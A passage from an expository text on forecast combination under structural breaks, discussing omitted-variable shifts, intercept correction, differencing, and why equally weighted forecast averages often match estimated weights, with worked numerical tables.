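When the correlation is 0.75, g is 1.125. The formulas give biases of 1 for the w-model and −1.125 for the z-model, which almost cancel in the average. The shift raised the w-model's MSFE from 0.63 to 1.64 and the z-model's from 1.20 to 2.52, but it raised the average's MSFE only from 0.29 to 0.31.

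When the correlation is −0.75, g is −1.125 and both biases are positive. The z-model's slope is now −0.125, so when z alone rises by 1, the outcome rises by 1 but the z-model's forecast falls by 0.125. Both models' forecasts are too low by about 1, so averaging them cannot remove the error. Even without the shift, the average was less accurate than the w-model at this correlation, and the shift widened the gap.

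Even with a favourable correlation, the average's good results depend on the two models' biases being similar in size. In another design, w and z are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, so g is zero and the z-model is unbiased. After a shift of one standard deviation, the average still had the lowest MSFE, at 0.95 against 1.28 for the z-model. After a shift of two standard deviations, its MSFE was higher than the z-model's (1.76 against 1.47) because half of the w-model's large bias remained in the average.

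The largest gains from averaging came when the two variables shifted in opposite directions despite a positive correlation. With the original standard deviations and a correlation of 0.75, the mean of z rose by 2 in the forecast period and the mean of w fell by 3, starting in the last period of the sample. The w-model's MSFE was 10.95, the z-model's was 27.61 and the average's was 1.37.

### A shift in a variable that every model omits

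Hendry and Clements also added a third variable, q, that neither investigator includes. It has an effect of 1, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with both w and z, which again have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. The mean of q rises by 1 in the last period of the sample and stays at that level in the forecast period. Both models now have intercepts. The table splits each MSFE into the squared average bias and a remainder.

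| Forecast | Average bias | MSFE | Squared average bias | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w-model | 0.94 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| z-model | 0.95 | 3.40 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Equal average | 0.94 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 1.15 |

The biases are slightly below 1 because one of the 20 sample observations came after the shift, so the intercepts absorbed about a twentieth of it. Pooling did not change this bias, but it reduced the MSFE by 0.62 because the models' other errors, which average zero, partly offset each other, as they do in a stable world. When q shifted by 2 instead of 1, pooling again reduced the MSFE by 0.62, from 5.35 to 4.73, but this was only 12 percent, compared with 23 percent for the smaller shift.

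The surge in US inflation in 2021 resembles this case. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) puts average inflation that year at 6.93 percent. Forecasts made during the year averaged 3.89 percent in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and 3.37 percent in the Blue Chip consensus, which averages many private forecasts. In January the consensus was 2.0 percent, and the ten highest forecasts averaged only 0.8 points more than the ten lowest. Even the ten highest averaged less than 3 percent, so no ordinary weighting of the forecasts could have come close to the outcome.

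The exact size of the forecast error is uncertain because, as Stevanović notes, the sources forecast different measures. By December the Blue Chip forecasters almost agreed on 4.6 percent, which suggests that their measure ended the year well below 6.93 percent.

### Why weights fitted before the shift can mislead

Past data show how the models' errors were related before the shift, but not which variable will shift next. Put a weight λ on the w-model and 1 − λ on the z-model. After z shifts, the bias of the pooled forecast is

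[λβ₂ − (1 − λ)β₁g]τ

In the main example, with a correlation of 0.75, the pooled forecast's bias after the shift is zero when λ is 0.53. Before the shift, the MSFE is lowest when λ is 0.61, because the w-model has the smaller errors. The w-model omits the variable that shifts, so a weight of 0.61 leaves part of that model's bias in the pooled forecast.

| Shift in z | Equal weights, MSFE | Weights fitted before the shift, MSFE |
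|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.37 | 0.52 |

Fitted weights can also forecast better than equal weights after a shift. When Hendry and Clements swapped the two standard deviations, making z the more variable regressor, the fitted weight on the w-model fell to 0.39. The bias-free weight was 0.33. After a shift of one standard deviation, the fitted weights had an MSFE of 0.32, compared with 0.44 for equal weights. With the original standard deviations and a correlation of −0.75, the MSFE was 1.49 for fitted weights and 1.94 for equal weights. The fitted weights averaged 1.11 on the w-model and −0.11 on the z-model, and the resulting forecast was more accurate than the w-model alone, which had an MSFE of 1.64.

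Hendry and Clements base their case for equal weights on repeated shifts. A model may have the best record only because the variables it omits have not yet shifted. Fitted weights then favour that model, and the pooled forecast becomes less accurate when one of those variables shifts. They also reject the rule that a pool should contain only forecasts that add information in past data, because a simple forecast that adds nothing while the world is stable may become the most accurate after a shift.

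### Intercept correction and differencing

After the omitted term's mean shifts, forecasts from the old coefficients stay biased for as long as the new mean lasts. An intercept correction adds the latest forecast error, or an average of recent errors, to the next forecast. If the errors vary independently around a constant bias, a correction based on one post-shift error removes the bias but doubles the error variance. Averaging four post-shift errors also removes the bias, but raises the variance by only a quarter.

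The table applies this rule to the equal average in the examples above, assuming a large estimation sample and a lasting shift of 1.

| Variable that shifts | No correction, MSFE | Add the last error | Add the mean of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, correlation 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| z, correlation −0.75 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| q, missing from both models | 2.03 | 2.05 | 1.28 |

In the first row, pooling has already removed almost all the bias, so a correction only adds noise. In the last row, correction and pooling remove different errors. The w-model alone has an MSFE of 2.60 without a correction and 2.00 when corrected by the mean of its last four errors. Pooling without a correction gives 2.03, and pooling with a correction gives 1.28.

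An intercept correction cannot help in the first period after a shift, because no past error reflects the shift yet, but pooling can, provided the models' biases have opposite signs. A correction can also make forecasts worse if the shift is brief. If q returned to its old mean after one period, adding the last error would make the next forecast too high by 1 on average.

*postshock* (2026), which introduces a software package of the same name for forecasting after sudden shocks, cites work by Chevillon showing that the value of intercept corrections depends on the forecast horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

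Differencing is a related remedy for models that pull forecasts toward a long-run mean. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, identify a change in that mean as the most damaging kind of break, because the forecasts keep returning to the old mean. Suppose a series closes half the gap to its mean each period, and the mean jumps from 0 to 4. Without noise, the series goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. The old model forecasts half of the previous value, so its forecasts are 0, 1 and 1.5.

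| Forecasting method | Error in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeat the last change | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Differenced model | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The differenced model forecasts that the next change will be half the last one. Its forecast equals the old model's forecast plus the last error, so differencing here is a form of intercept correction. Forecasting that the next change will equal the last one requires no estimated model. Clements and Hendry explain that this still works because the last change reflects every shift and every omitted variable, whether or not the forecaster knows about them.

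Both methods also make the forecasts noisier. With a noise variance of 1, the old model has an MSFE of 1 in a stable period and 5 after the shift. The differenced model has an MSFE of 2 both in a stable period and from the second period after the shift. A forecaster who expects frequent large shifts may find the extra noise acceptable, as in the UK output example, where differencing the better trend beat every combination. *Forecasting* (2020) adds that some of these transformations turn a model into a naive forecast that is often difficult to beat.

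A forecaster who cannot tell whether a correction will help can pool the corrected and uncorrected forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) weights the two by their realised losses, so a harmful correction loses weight as its errors accumulate. The paper also cites Castle and colleagues' finding that a model that describes a past shift well can forecast worse than one that ignores the shift.

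Changes in how long errors persist can also make a correction harmful. Liu and Vasnev simulated 120 periods in which the forecast errors became much less persistent halfway through. After the change, adding half the last pooled error to the next forecast raised the MSFE by 11 percent. Estimating the fraction from all past errors instead raised it by 21 percent, because the estimate still reflected the earlier persistence. When persistence rose, both versions helped, and the fixed fraction again did better.

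### Old data as the omission of a break term

Re-estimating the models after a shift does not remove the bias immediately, because most of the data still come from before it. Clements and Hendry show that a break is an omitted term. If D is 0 before the break and 1 afterward, a regression that includes D and its products with the other regressors has constant coefficients over the full sample. A full-sample regression without these terms is misspecified, so whether the data contain a break depends partly on the model.

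If only the intercept changes, a full-sample regression captures a share of the change equal to the share of observations after the break, and the rest becomes forecast bias. In one of Hendry and Clements's simulations, the intercept in the equation for y rose by 0.8 after the 15th of 20 observations. The expected bias is therefore 0.8 × 15/20 = 0.60, and the simulated bias was 0.61 for both models and their average. With only two observations after the break, the simulated bias was about 0.73.

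By contrast, when the slope on z doubled after the 15th observation, the forecasts had almost no average bias, because z averages zero. They were still wrong in individual situations, and the w-model's MSFE rose from 0.63 to 2.36. Pooling the two models gave an MSFE of 1.31, with the correlation again at 0.75.

Leaving out the break term can nevertheless improve a forecast, just as leaving out a weak predictor can. Suppose a forecaster estimates only a mean and has 80 observations from before the break and 20 from after it, with a noise variance of 1. The full sample gives a bias of 0.8δ and an estimation variance of 0.01, while the last 20 observations give no bias but a variance of 0.05. The table shows the excess error, which is the squared bias plus the estimation variance.

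| Size of break, δ | All 100 observations | Last 20 only | Equal average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.060 |

The break-even size of 0.25 equals the standard error of the estimated break, √(1/80 + 1/20), and the same rule applies to a weak predictor. At that size, averaging the forecasts from the two samples beats either forecast alone. This is equivalent to giving each old observation a sixth of the weight of a recent one.

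An earlier method by Pesaran and Timmermann extends the estimation sample back past the last break for as long as the lower variance outweighs the bias, giving every observation a weight of either one or zero. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, generalise this method by giving each stable period its own weight and choosing the weights that minimise the expected squared prediction error. They report lower errors in simulations. Their theory treats the break dates as known, but in practice a forecaster has to estimate them.

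The most relevant data may not be the most recent. Stevanović argues that models missed the 2021 inflation surge because decades of stable prices dominated their samples. A simple time-series model estimated on the full sample predicted inflation of about 3.5 percent. Adding the errors it had made in 1978 and 1979 raised the forecast to 6.83 percent, and re-estimating the model on data from 1973 to 1980 also brought the forecast much closer to the outcome. Supply problems and rising commodity prices were visible by December 2020, so a forecaster could have made the comparison with the 1970s. But the result covers one episode, and Stevanović chose the comparison years after the surge.

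### When the distribution of the regressors changes

A shift in an included regressor can also create bias if the model has the wrong shape. For example, when x has mean 0 and variance 1, the best straight-line fit to the earlier curve, 2x + (x² − 1)/√2, is 2x, with a mean squared bias of 1. If the mean of x then rises to 1, the line's forecasts are too low by 0.71 on average and the mean squared bias rises to 3.5. The best line for the new values of x has a slope of 3.41 and would reduce the mean squared bias to 1 again.

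The forecaster can move toward that line by giving more weight to past observations that resemble the new ones. The full correction weights each observation by the density ratio, which measures how common its value of x is in the new population relative to the old one. These weights can be so uneven that a few observations dominate the fit. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) raises the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary least squares and 1 gives the full correction, and then averages the forecasts from a range of powers.

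The table below shows the trade-off for the curve. The last column gives the number of equally weighted observations that would average out as much noise as 100 weighted ones.

| Power of the density ratio | Mean squared bias | Equivalent observations out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 37 |

The method assumes that the average outcome at each value of the regressors stays the same. This rules out the shifts that Hendry and Clements study. When the mean of z rises, y rises on average at every value of w, but the distribution of w does not change, so the w-model's investigator has nothing to reweight. Reweighting does not help the z-model either, because the old relationship between z and y was already a straight line. The method therefore corrects for omitted curves and interactions of observed regressors, but not for shifts in unobserved variables.

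Zhang and colleagues choose the averaging weights with a criterion related to the Mallows criterion. It penalises variance and distance from the fully corrected forecast, which is noisy but has the least bias. They prove that, when the linear model is wrong, the chosen average does as well in large samples as the best average of the same forecasts. When the linear model is correct, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the weight toward ordinary least squares, which is best in that case. The proofs require an upper limit on the density ratio, which their simulations satisfy but the curve example does not.

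In simulations with 50 to 200 observations, the linear model omitted cubic terms and an interaction. Ordinary least squares did well in small, noisy samples, and stronger corrections did better when the regressors explained more of the outcome. The model average stayed competitive in both settings. Estimating the density ratio also requires a sample of new regressor values. The simulations supplied 1,000, but someone forecasting next quarter's growth may have only one.

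Zhang and colleagues then used US birth records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. At all four sample sizes, the average with the growing penalty came closest to the best method in each trial. With 200 births from 2016, its mean squared error exceeded the best method's by 0.0005 square kilograms on average, compared with 0.0009 for ordinary least squares and 0.0010 for the full correction. The gain over ordinary least squares is tiny, about 0.0004 square kilograms, which is the square of 20 grams.

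## Why do equal weights often match or beat estimated ones?

Equally weighted averages of forecasts are often as accurate as, or more accurate than, averages with weights estimated from past data, even though equal weights use no information about which models have forecast well or how their errors are related. This is the forecast combination puzzle. According to Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, Clemen raised it in 1989, and Stock and Watson named it in 2004.

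Equal weights have performed well in several fields. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of macroeconomic forecasts and of investment portfolios, where splitting money equally between assets often beats an optimised split. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* reports large gains from simple averaging in forecasts of the Dow Jones index's volatility. Equal weights also beat estimated ones in Clark and McCracken's inflation forecasts.

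### The cost of estimating a weight

Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 1.25. If the first gets weight w, the MSFE of the average is

w² + 1.25(1 − w)² = 0.556 + 2.25(w − 0.556)²

The best weight is 1.25/2.25 = 0.556, and the lowest MSFE is also 0.556. Equal weights give an MSFE of 0.5625, only 1.25 percent higher.

If the forecaster estimates the weight, and the estimate is right on average and independent of the new errors, its variance v adds 2.25v to the MSFE. Equal weights add 2.25 × 0.056², so they have the lower MSFE whenever the standard error of the estimated weight exceeds 0.056.

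Getting the standard error that low takes a lot of data. The forecaster can estimate w by regressing the second forecast's past errors on the difference between the two forecasts' errors. With n past errors, the variance of the estimate is about 0.556/(2.25n), so estimation raises the MSFE by a fraction of about 1/n. Estimated weights break even with equal weights at 80 observations, or 20 years of quarterly forecasts. With M forecasts and weights that sum to one, the forecaster must estimate M − 1 weights, which raises the MSFE by a fraction of about (M − 1)/n. For ten forecasts and 80 observations, that is about 11 percent, more than the best weights are likely to gain over equal weights if the forecasts are of similar quality. These figures assume that the errors are independent over time and have constant variances.

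Uncorrelated errors are also unusual, because all forecasts of the same outcome miss the same noise in it. If we add shared noise with a variance of 4 to both errors, the best weight is still 0.556 and equal weights still raise the mean squared error by only 0.007. But the noise makes the best weight harder to estimate, so the break-even point rises from 80 observations to about 656. Chan and Pauwels show more generally that if each error is split into a part that all the forecasts share and the forecast's own deviation from it, the best weights depend only on the deviations.

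Omitted terms can make the weights worth estimating. In the earlier example of the w-model and the z-model with a correlation of 0.75, equal weights have an MSFE about 13 percent above the minimum, so estimated weights break even with only about eight observations. This agrees with the simulations of Hendry and Clements, in which estimated weights did slightly better with samples of ten, as long as no variable shifted.

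### Estimation error as the explanation

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attribute the puzzle to this kind of estimation error, based on a small simulation and a reanalysis of a 2003 study by Stock and Watson. In the reanalysis, Smith and Wallis judged the advantage of equal weights too small to matter in practice.

They also recommend that a forecaster who estimates weights should ignore the covariances between the errors and weight each forecast by the inverse of its own MSFE, because estimating the covariances makes the weights less precise. For two equally accurate forecasts whose normally distributed errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the weight with 100 observations is about 0.15 if the forecaster estimates the covariance and 0.03 if not. Ignoring covariances also pulls the weights toward equality. In the example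 with shared noise, the error variances are 5 and 5.25, so the inverse-MSFE weight on the first forecast is 0.512. This is closer to one half than to the best weight of 0.556, but it gives a lower error variance than equal weights and is much easier to estimate than the best weight.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, object that the usual theory derives the best weights as if they were fixed numbers and only afterward estimates them. They treat the weights as random from the start. If the weight is independent of the forecasts f₁ and f₂, the variance of the combined forecast is the variance at the average weight plus

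var(w) × var(f₁ − f₂)

which is the 2.25v of the example. If the forecaster estimates weights and forecasts from the same data, the two are usually related. The combined forecast can then be biased by the covariance between w and f₁ − f₂, even when both forecasts are unbiased. Claeskens and colleagues conclude that nothing guarantees that an "optimal" combination beats equal weights, or even the individual forecasts.

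Their simulations use a series that depends on its last two values. One forecast uses only the latest value and the other uses only the value before it, so each omits a relevant term. The forecasts' coefficients are known, so the forecaster estimates only the weight, using 30 observations. The table gives the variance of the combined forecast's error over a million repetitions.

| Effects of the last two values | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring the covariance | Estimated with the covariance |
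|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5 and −0.8 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first two rows the forecasts are about equally accurate, and estimating the weight with the covariance makes the combined forecast 3 to 4 percent less accurate. This matches the 1/n rule, since the 30 observations give 28 pairs of errors. In the last two rows one forecast is much better than the other, and either kind of estimated weight improves accuracy more than estimation error reduces it. The bias from the link between weights and forecasts was negligible throughout.

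The way researchers measure accuracy may partly explain why equal weights do so well. Chan and Pauwels point out that an MSFE calculated from a few forecasts is a rough estimate. In their simulations, an equal average of two wrong models had a lower measured MSFE than the true model in more than 40 percent of trials with five forecasts. Under 4 percent of the trials showed a statistically significant difference, which is about what chance would produce. The average had the lower measured MSFE less often as the number of forecasts grew. Such sampling error can explain isolated wins for equal weights, but it doesn't systematically favour either method.

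### Shrinking the weights toward equality

Blanc and Setzer (2020), in *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, describe the choice of weights as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights don't depend on the training data, so they have no estimation variance. But they can be biased, because with two forecasts they stay at one half even if the best weight for one of them is 0.556. Fitted weights remove that bias but add variance.

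The bias here is in the weights and is separate from the bias that omitted terms cause in the forecasts. Even the best weights leave any bias that all the models share. Equal weights can be badly biased as estimates of the best weights even when two forecasts are unbiased in every situation, if one is noisier than the other.

Blanc and Setzer derive a compromise that moves the fitted weights part of the way toward equality. In the two-forecast example, suppose the forecaster keeps a share s of the fitted weight's distance from one half. The MSFE exceeds its minimum by

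2.25[(1 − s)² × 0.056² + s²v]

and the best share is 0.056²/(0.056² + v). This is the same calculation as for a weak predictor, with the distance between the best weight and one half in place of the predictor's effect.

| Standard error of fitted weight | Equal weights, MSFE | Fitted weight, MSFE | Best share kept | Shrunk weight, MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.5625 | 0.5576 | 0.77 | 0.5571 |
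| 0.056 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.50 | 0.5590 |
| 0.1 | 0.5625 | 0.5781 | 0.24 | 0.5609 |
| 0.2 | 0.5625 | 0.6456 | 0.07 | 0.5620 |

The compromise beats both alternatives in every row, though it barely improves on equal weights when the fitted weight is very imprecise. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the share, which reduces the gain. Blanc and Setzer tested their formula on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the survey's errors probably violate the usual assumptions about how errors are distributed. The method beat both equal and fitted weights when the assumptions held, for example after they standardised the training data.

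### What constraints on the weights do

Forecasters often restrict the weights without explicitly shrinking them. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* derives the effect of each restriction when forecasters estimate the weights by regressing outcomes on forecasts. Its bias results assume that some weighted combination of the forecasts, possibly with a constant, equals the conditional mean exactly, so they do not cover a pool in which every model omits the same variable.

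A constant is necessary if the conditional mean differs from the best weighted sum of the forecasts by a fixed amount. In that case, only the regression with a constant and no restrictions on the weights is unbiased.

When no constant is necessary, unrestricted weights have no bias. Forcing them to sum to one, or to lie between zero and one, can introduce bias because the restriction may exclude the right weights, and imposing both restrictions can introduce more. Variance, by contrast, is highest for unrestricted weights with a constant, lower without the constant, and lower again when the weights must sum to one. For weights between zero and one, the paper derives only an upper limit on the variance, and with M forecasts this limit is M times smaller if the weights must also sum to one. Equal weights are a single fixed point in the most restricted set, so they have no estimation variance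 and at least as much bias as the best point in that set.

Weights that sum to one also make the errors less persistent. The combined forecast minus the outcome equals

(Σw_m − 1)y + Σw_m(f_m − y)

If the weights sum to 1.1, a tenth of the outcome itself enters the error, so a slowly moving outcome produces slowly moving errors.

In one of the paper's simulations, restricting the weights makes the fit much worse. The outcome depends on independent regressors, and each of 11 models uses a different block of them. The right combination is the sum of the forecasts, so every weight should be one and the weights should sum to 11. With 10,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, the average squared residual was 1.01 with unrestricted weights and 6.10 with non-negative weights that summed to one. Requiring only that the weights be non-negative barely worsened the fit, since weights of one satisfy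 that restriction. Requiring only that they sum to one raised the residual to just 1.04, which is possible if some forecast varies so little that giving it a large negative weight barely affects the fit.

Less restricted weights generally forecast new data better too. The exceptions occurred when the regressors often took extreme values and the models shared regressors, which made their forecasts highly correlated. Economic forecasters rarely have close to 10,000 observations, so these simulations probably understate the value of restrictions.

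The paper also proposes a way to choose between restrictions. The forecaster randomly divides the data into three parts, estimates the models on the first and the weights on the second, and uses the errors in the third to construct prediction intervals. The forecaster then chooses the restriction that gives the shortest interval. With time series, a random division mixes past and future observations, so the result may be too optimistic.

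### A diagnostic for equal weights

Feng and colleagues find that equal weights are exactly right when a vector of ones is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, a condition they call the "Golden Criterion". This means that every row of the matrix has the same sum, or equivalently, every forecast's error has the same covariance with the average error. If one forecast had a lower covariance than the rest, shifting a little weight to it would reduce the variance of the average.

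With two forecasts, equal weights are best only if the error variances are equal. With three or more, equal weights can be best even when the variances differ. Suppose the variances are 1, 1.2 and 1.2, the first error has a covariance of 0.5 with each of the others, and those two have a covariance of 0.3. Every row of the error covariance matrix then sums to 2, so equal weights are best even though the first forecast is the most accurate.

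Chan and Pauwels proved an equivalent condition in 2015, although Feng and colleagues describe theirs as missing from earlier work. The newer contribution is a method for using the condition, in which the forecaster fits weights on one period, then uses a second period to choose how far to move them toward equality. An explicit formula for the best amount comes from Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition of the average's squared error into accuracy and disagreement. If the fitted weights are already equal, the second step changes nothing.

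To check whether real data come close to the condition, Feng and colleagues compare the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix with the sum of all its entries divided by the number of forecasts. The two are equal if the vector of ones is an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue. This check can mislead when the outcome is noisy. Take two forecasts whose own errors are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4, and add shared noise with a variance of 100. The largest eigenvalue is 202.51 and the scaled sum is 202.50, which suggests that equal weights are almost ideal. But the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which reduce the MSFE from 101.25 to 100.8. This reduction of less than half a percent is negligible for many purposes, but it matters for stock returns, where forecasters compete over gains of that size.

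### Averaging one-predictor regressions for stock returns

In 2010 Rapach, Strauss and Zhou forecast US stock returns by averaging regressions that each used one predictor. If more than one predictor matters, every one of these models is misspecified because it omits the others, but their average still became a standard benchmark.

As in complete subset regression, averaging shrinks the slopes. An equal average of 13 such forecasts keeps the full historical average return but divides every slope by 13. Suppose, for example, that the 13 predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, each has a squared effect of 0.005, the noise variance is 1, and there are 100 observations. The table omits the error in estimating the historical average, which all the forecasts share.

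| Forecast | Mean squared bias | Estimation variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0.065 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Regression on one predictor | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Regression on all 13 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Equal average of 13 one-predictor regressions | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.056 |

Each one-predictor regression forecasts worse than the historical average, yet the average of their forecasts does better. This combined forecast captures only about 15 percent of the signal that the historical average misses, but it has almost no estimation variance. Removing the bias would require a weight of one on each model's departure from the historical average, which reproduces the regression on all 13 predictors, the worst choice in the table. The gain from averaging is about 0.8 percent of the MSFE, and it would be larger if predictors that work in the same direction were positively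 correlated.

Tests on actual returns have given mixed results. In Elliott and colleagues' test for 1965 to 2010, the average of one-predictor regressions beat the historical average. Feng and colleagues re-examined the approach using monthly data, starting in 1996, on 13 predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, interest rates and inflation. They tested the forecasts on data from January 2007 to August 2019.

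At the one-month horizon, the dividend-price ratio was the only predictor that beat the historical average on its own, by 0.8 or 0.9 percent depending on the length of the first estimation sample. The equally weighted average and fitted weights both did slightly worse than the historical average. At horizons from three months to two years, the equally weighted average beat the historical average. Taking the median forecast, or leaving out the extreme forecasts before averaging, gave a similar pattern.

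Weights based on past accuracy, with recent errors counting more, did best at three and six months, where they reduced the MSFE by 5 and 13 percent. Fitted weights were among the worst methods at short horizons but among the best at one and two years. The gains appear much larger at the longest horizons, up to 57 percent for the accuracy-based weights at two years, but the test period contains only about six separate two-year periods.

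Feng and colleagues' shrunk weights beat the historical average in one-month forecasts by up to 5.4 percent, however they divided the data between the method's two steps. In the division they examine most closely, the method moved the weights more than 90 percent of the way to equality in about two thirds of the one-month forecasts and 85 percent of the three-month forecasts.

That division used only six months of errors to fit 13 weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the errors perfectly. Heavy shrinkage is sensible here, but it is weak evidence that the best weights are close to equal.

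When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, their method still performed best at the one-month horizon, but forecasts overall became less accurate relative to the historical average. They note that this agrees with a 2024 re-examination by Denk and Löffler. The success of averaging for stock returns depends on the period and the horizon, and some of the gains in the earlier data may not last.

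### Bad models in the pool

Hansen objects that equal weighting makes sense only if all the models are reasonable, because including a terrible model makes the simple average worse. He therefore considers the method incomplete without a rule for choosing the models, and such a rule takes away its simplicity.

Equal weights can greatly increase the MSFE when one forecast is much less accurate than the others. Suppose ten forecasts have uncorrelated errors with a variance of 1, so that their equal average has an MSFE of 0.10. Adding an eleventh forecast with an error variance of 25 raises this to 0.29. The best weights would give the eleventh forecast 0.4 percent of the total and keep the MSFE at 0.10. Estimating all the weights from 80 past errors would add only about 0.01 to that, so estimated weights would be the better choice here.

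This advice changes if all the errors also share noise with a variance of 4. The MSFE is then 4.29 with equal weights and 4.10 with the best ones, but about 4.6 with weights estimated from 80 observations. Estimating every weight is therefore worse than keeping the bad model in an equally weighted average. Dropping that model and averaging the other ten equally is better than either, with an MSFE of 4.10.

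The size of the omitted terms explains much of the contrast between Hansen's simulations and the stock-return results. In the simulations, a model with no regressors could miss a signal with up to nine times the variance of the noise. In the stock-return example, the whole signal had only 0.065 times the variance of the noise, so omitting it could not make any model much worse than the others. Equal weights are safer in such a pool, but a forecaster has to know that the omitted terms are small. Dropping models because of their past errors is itself a rough form of weight estimation, in which each weight is either zero or an equal share.
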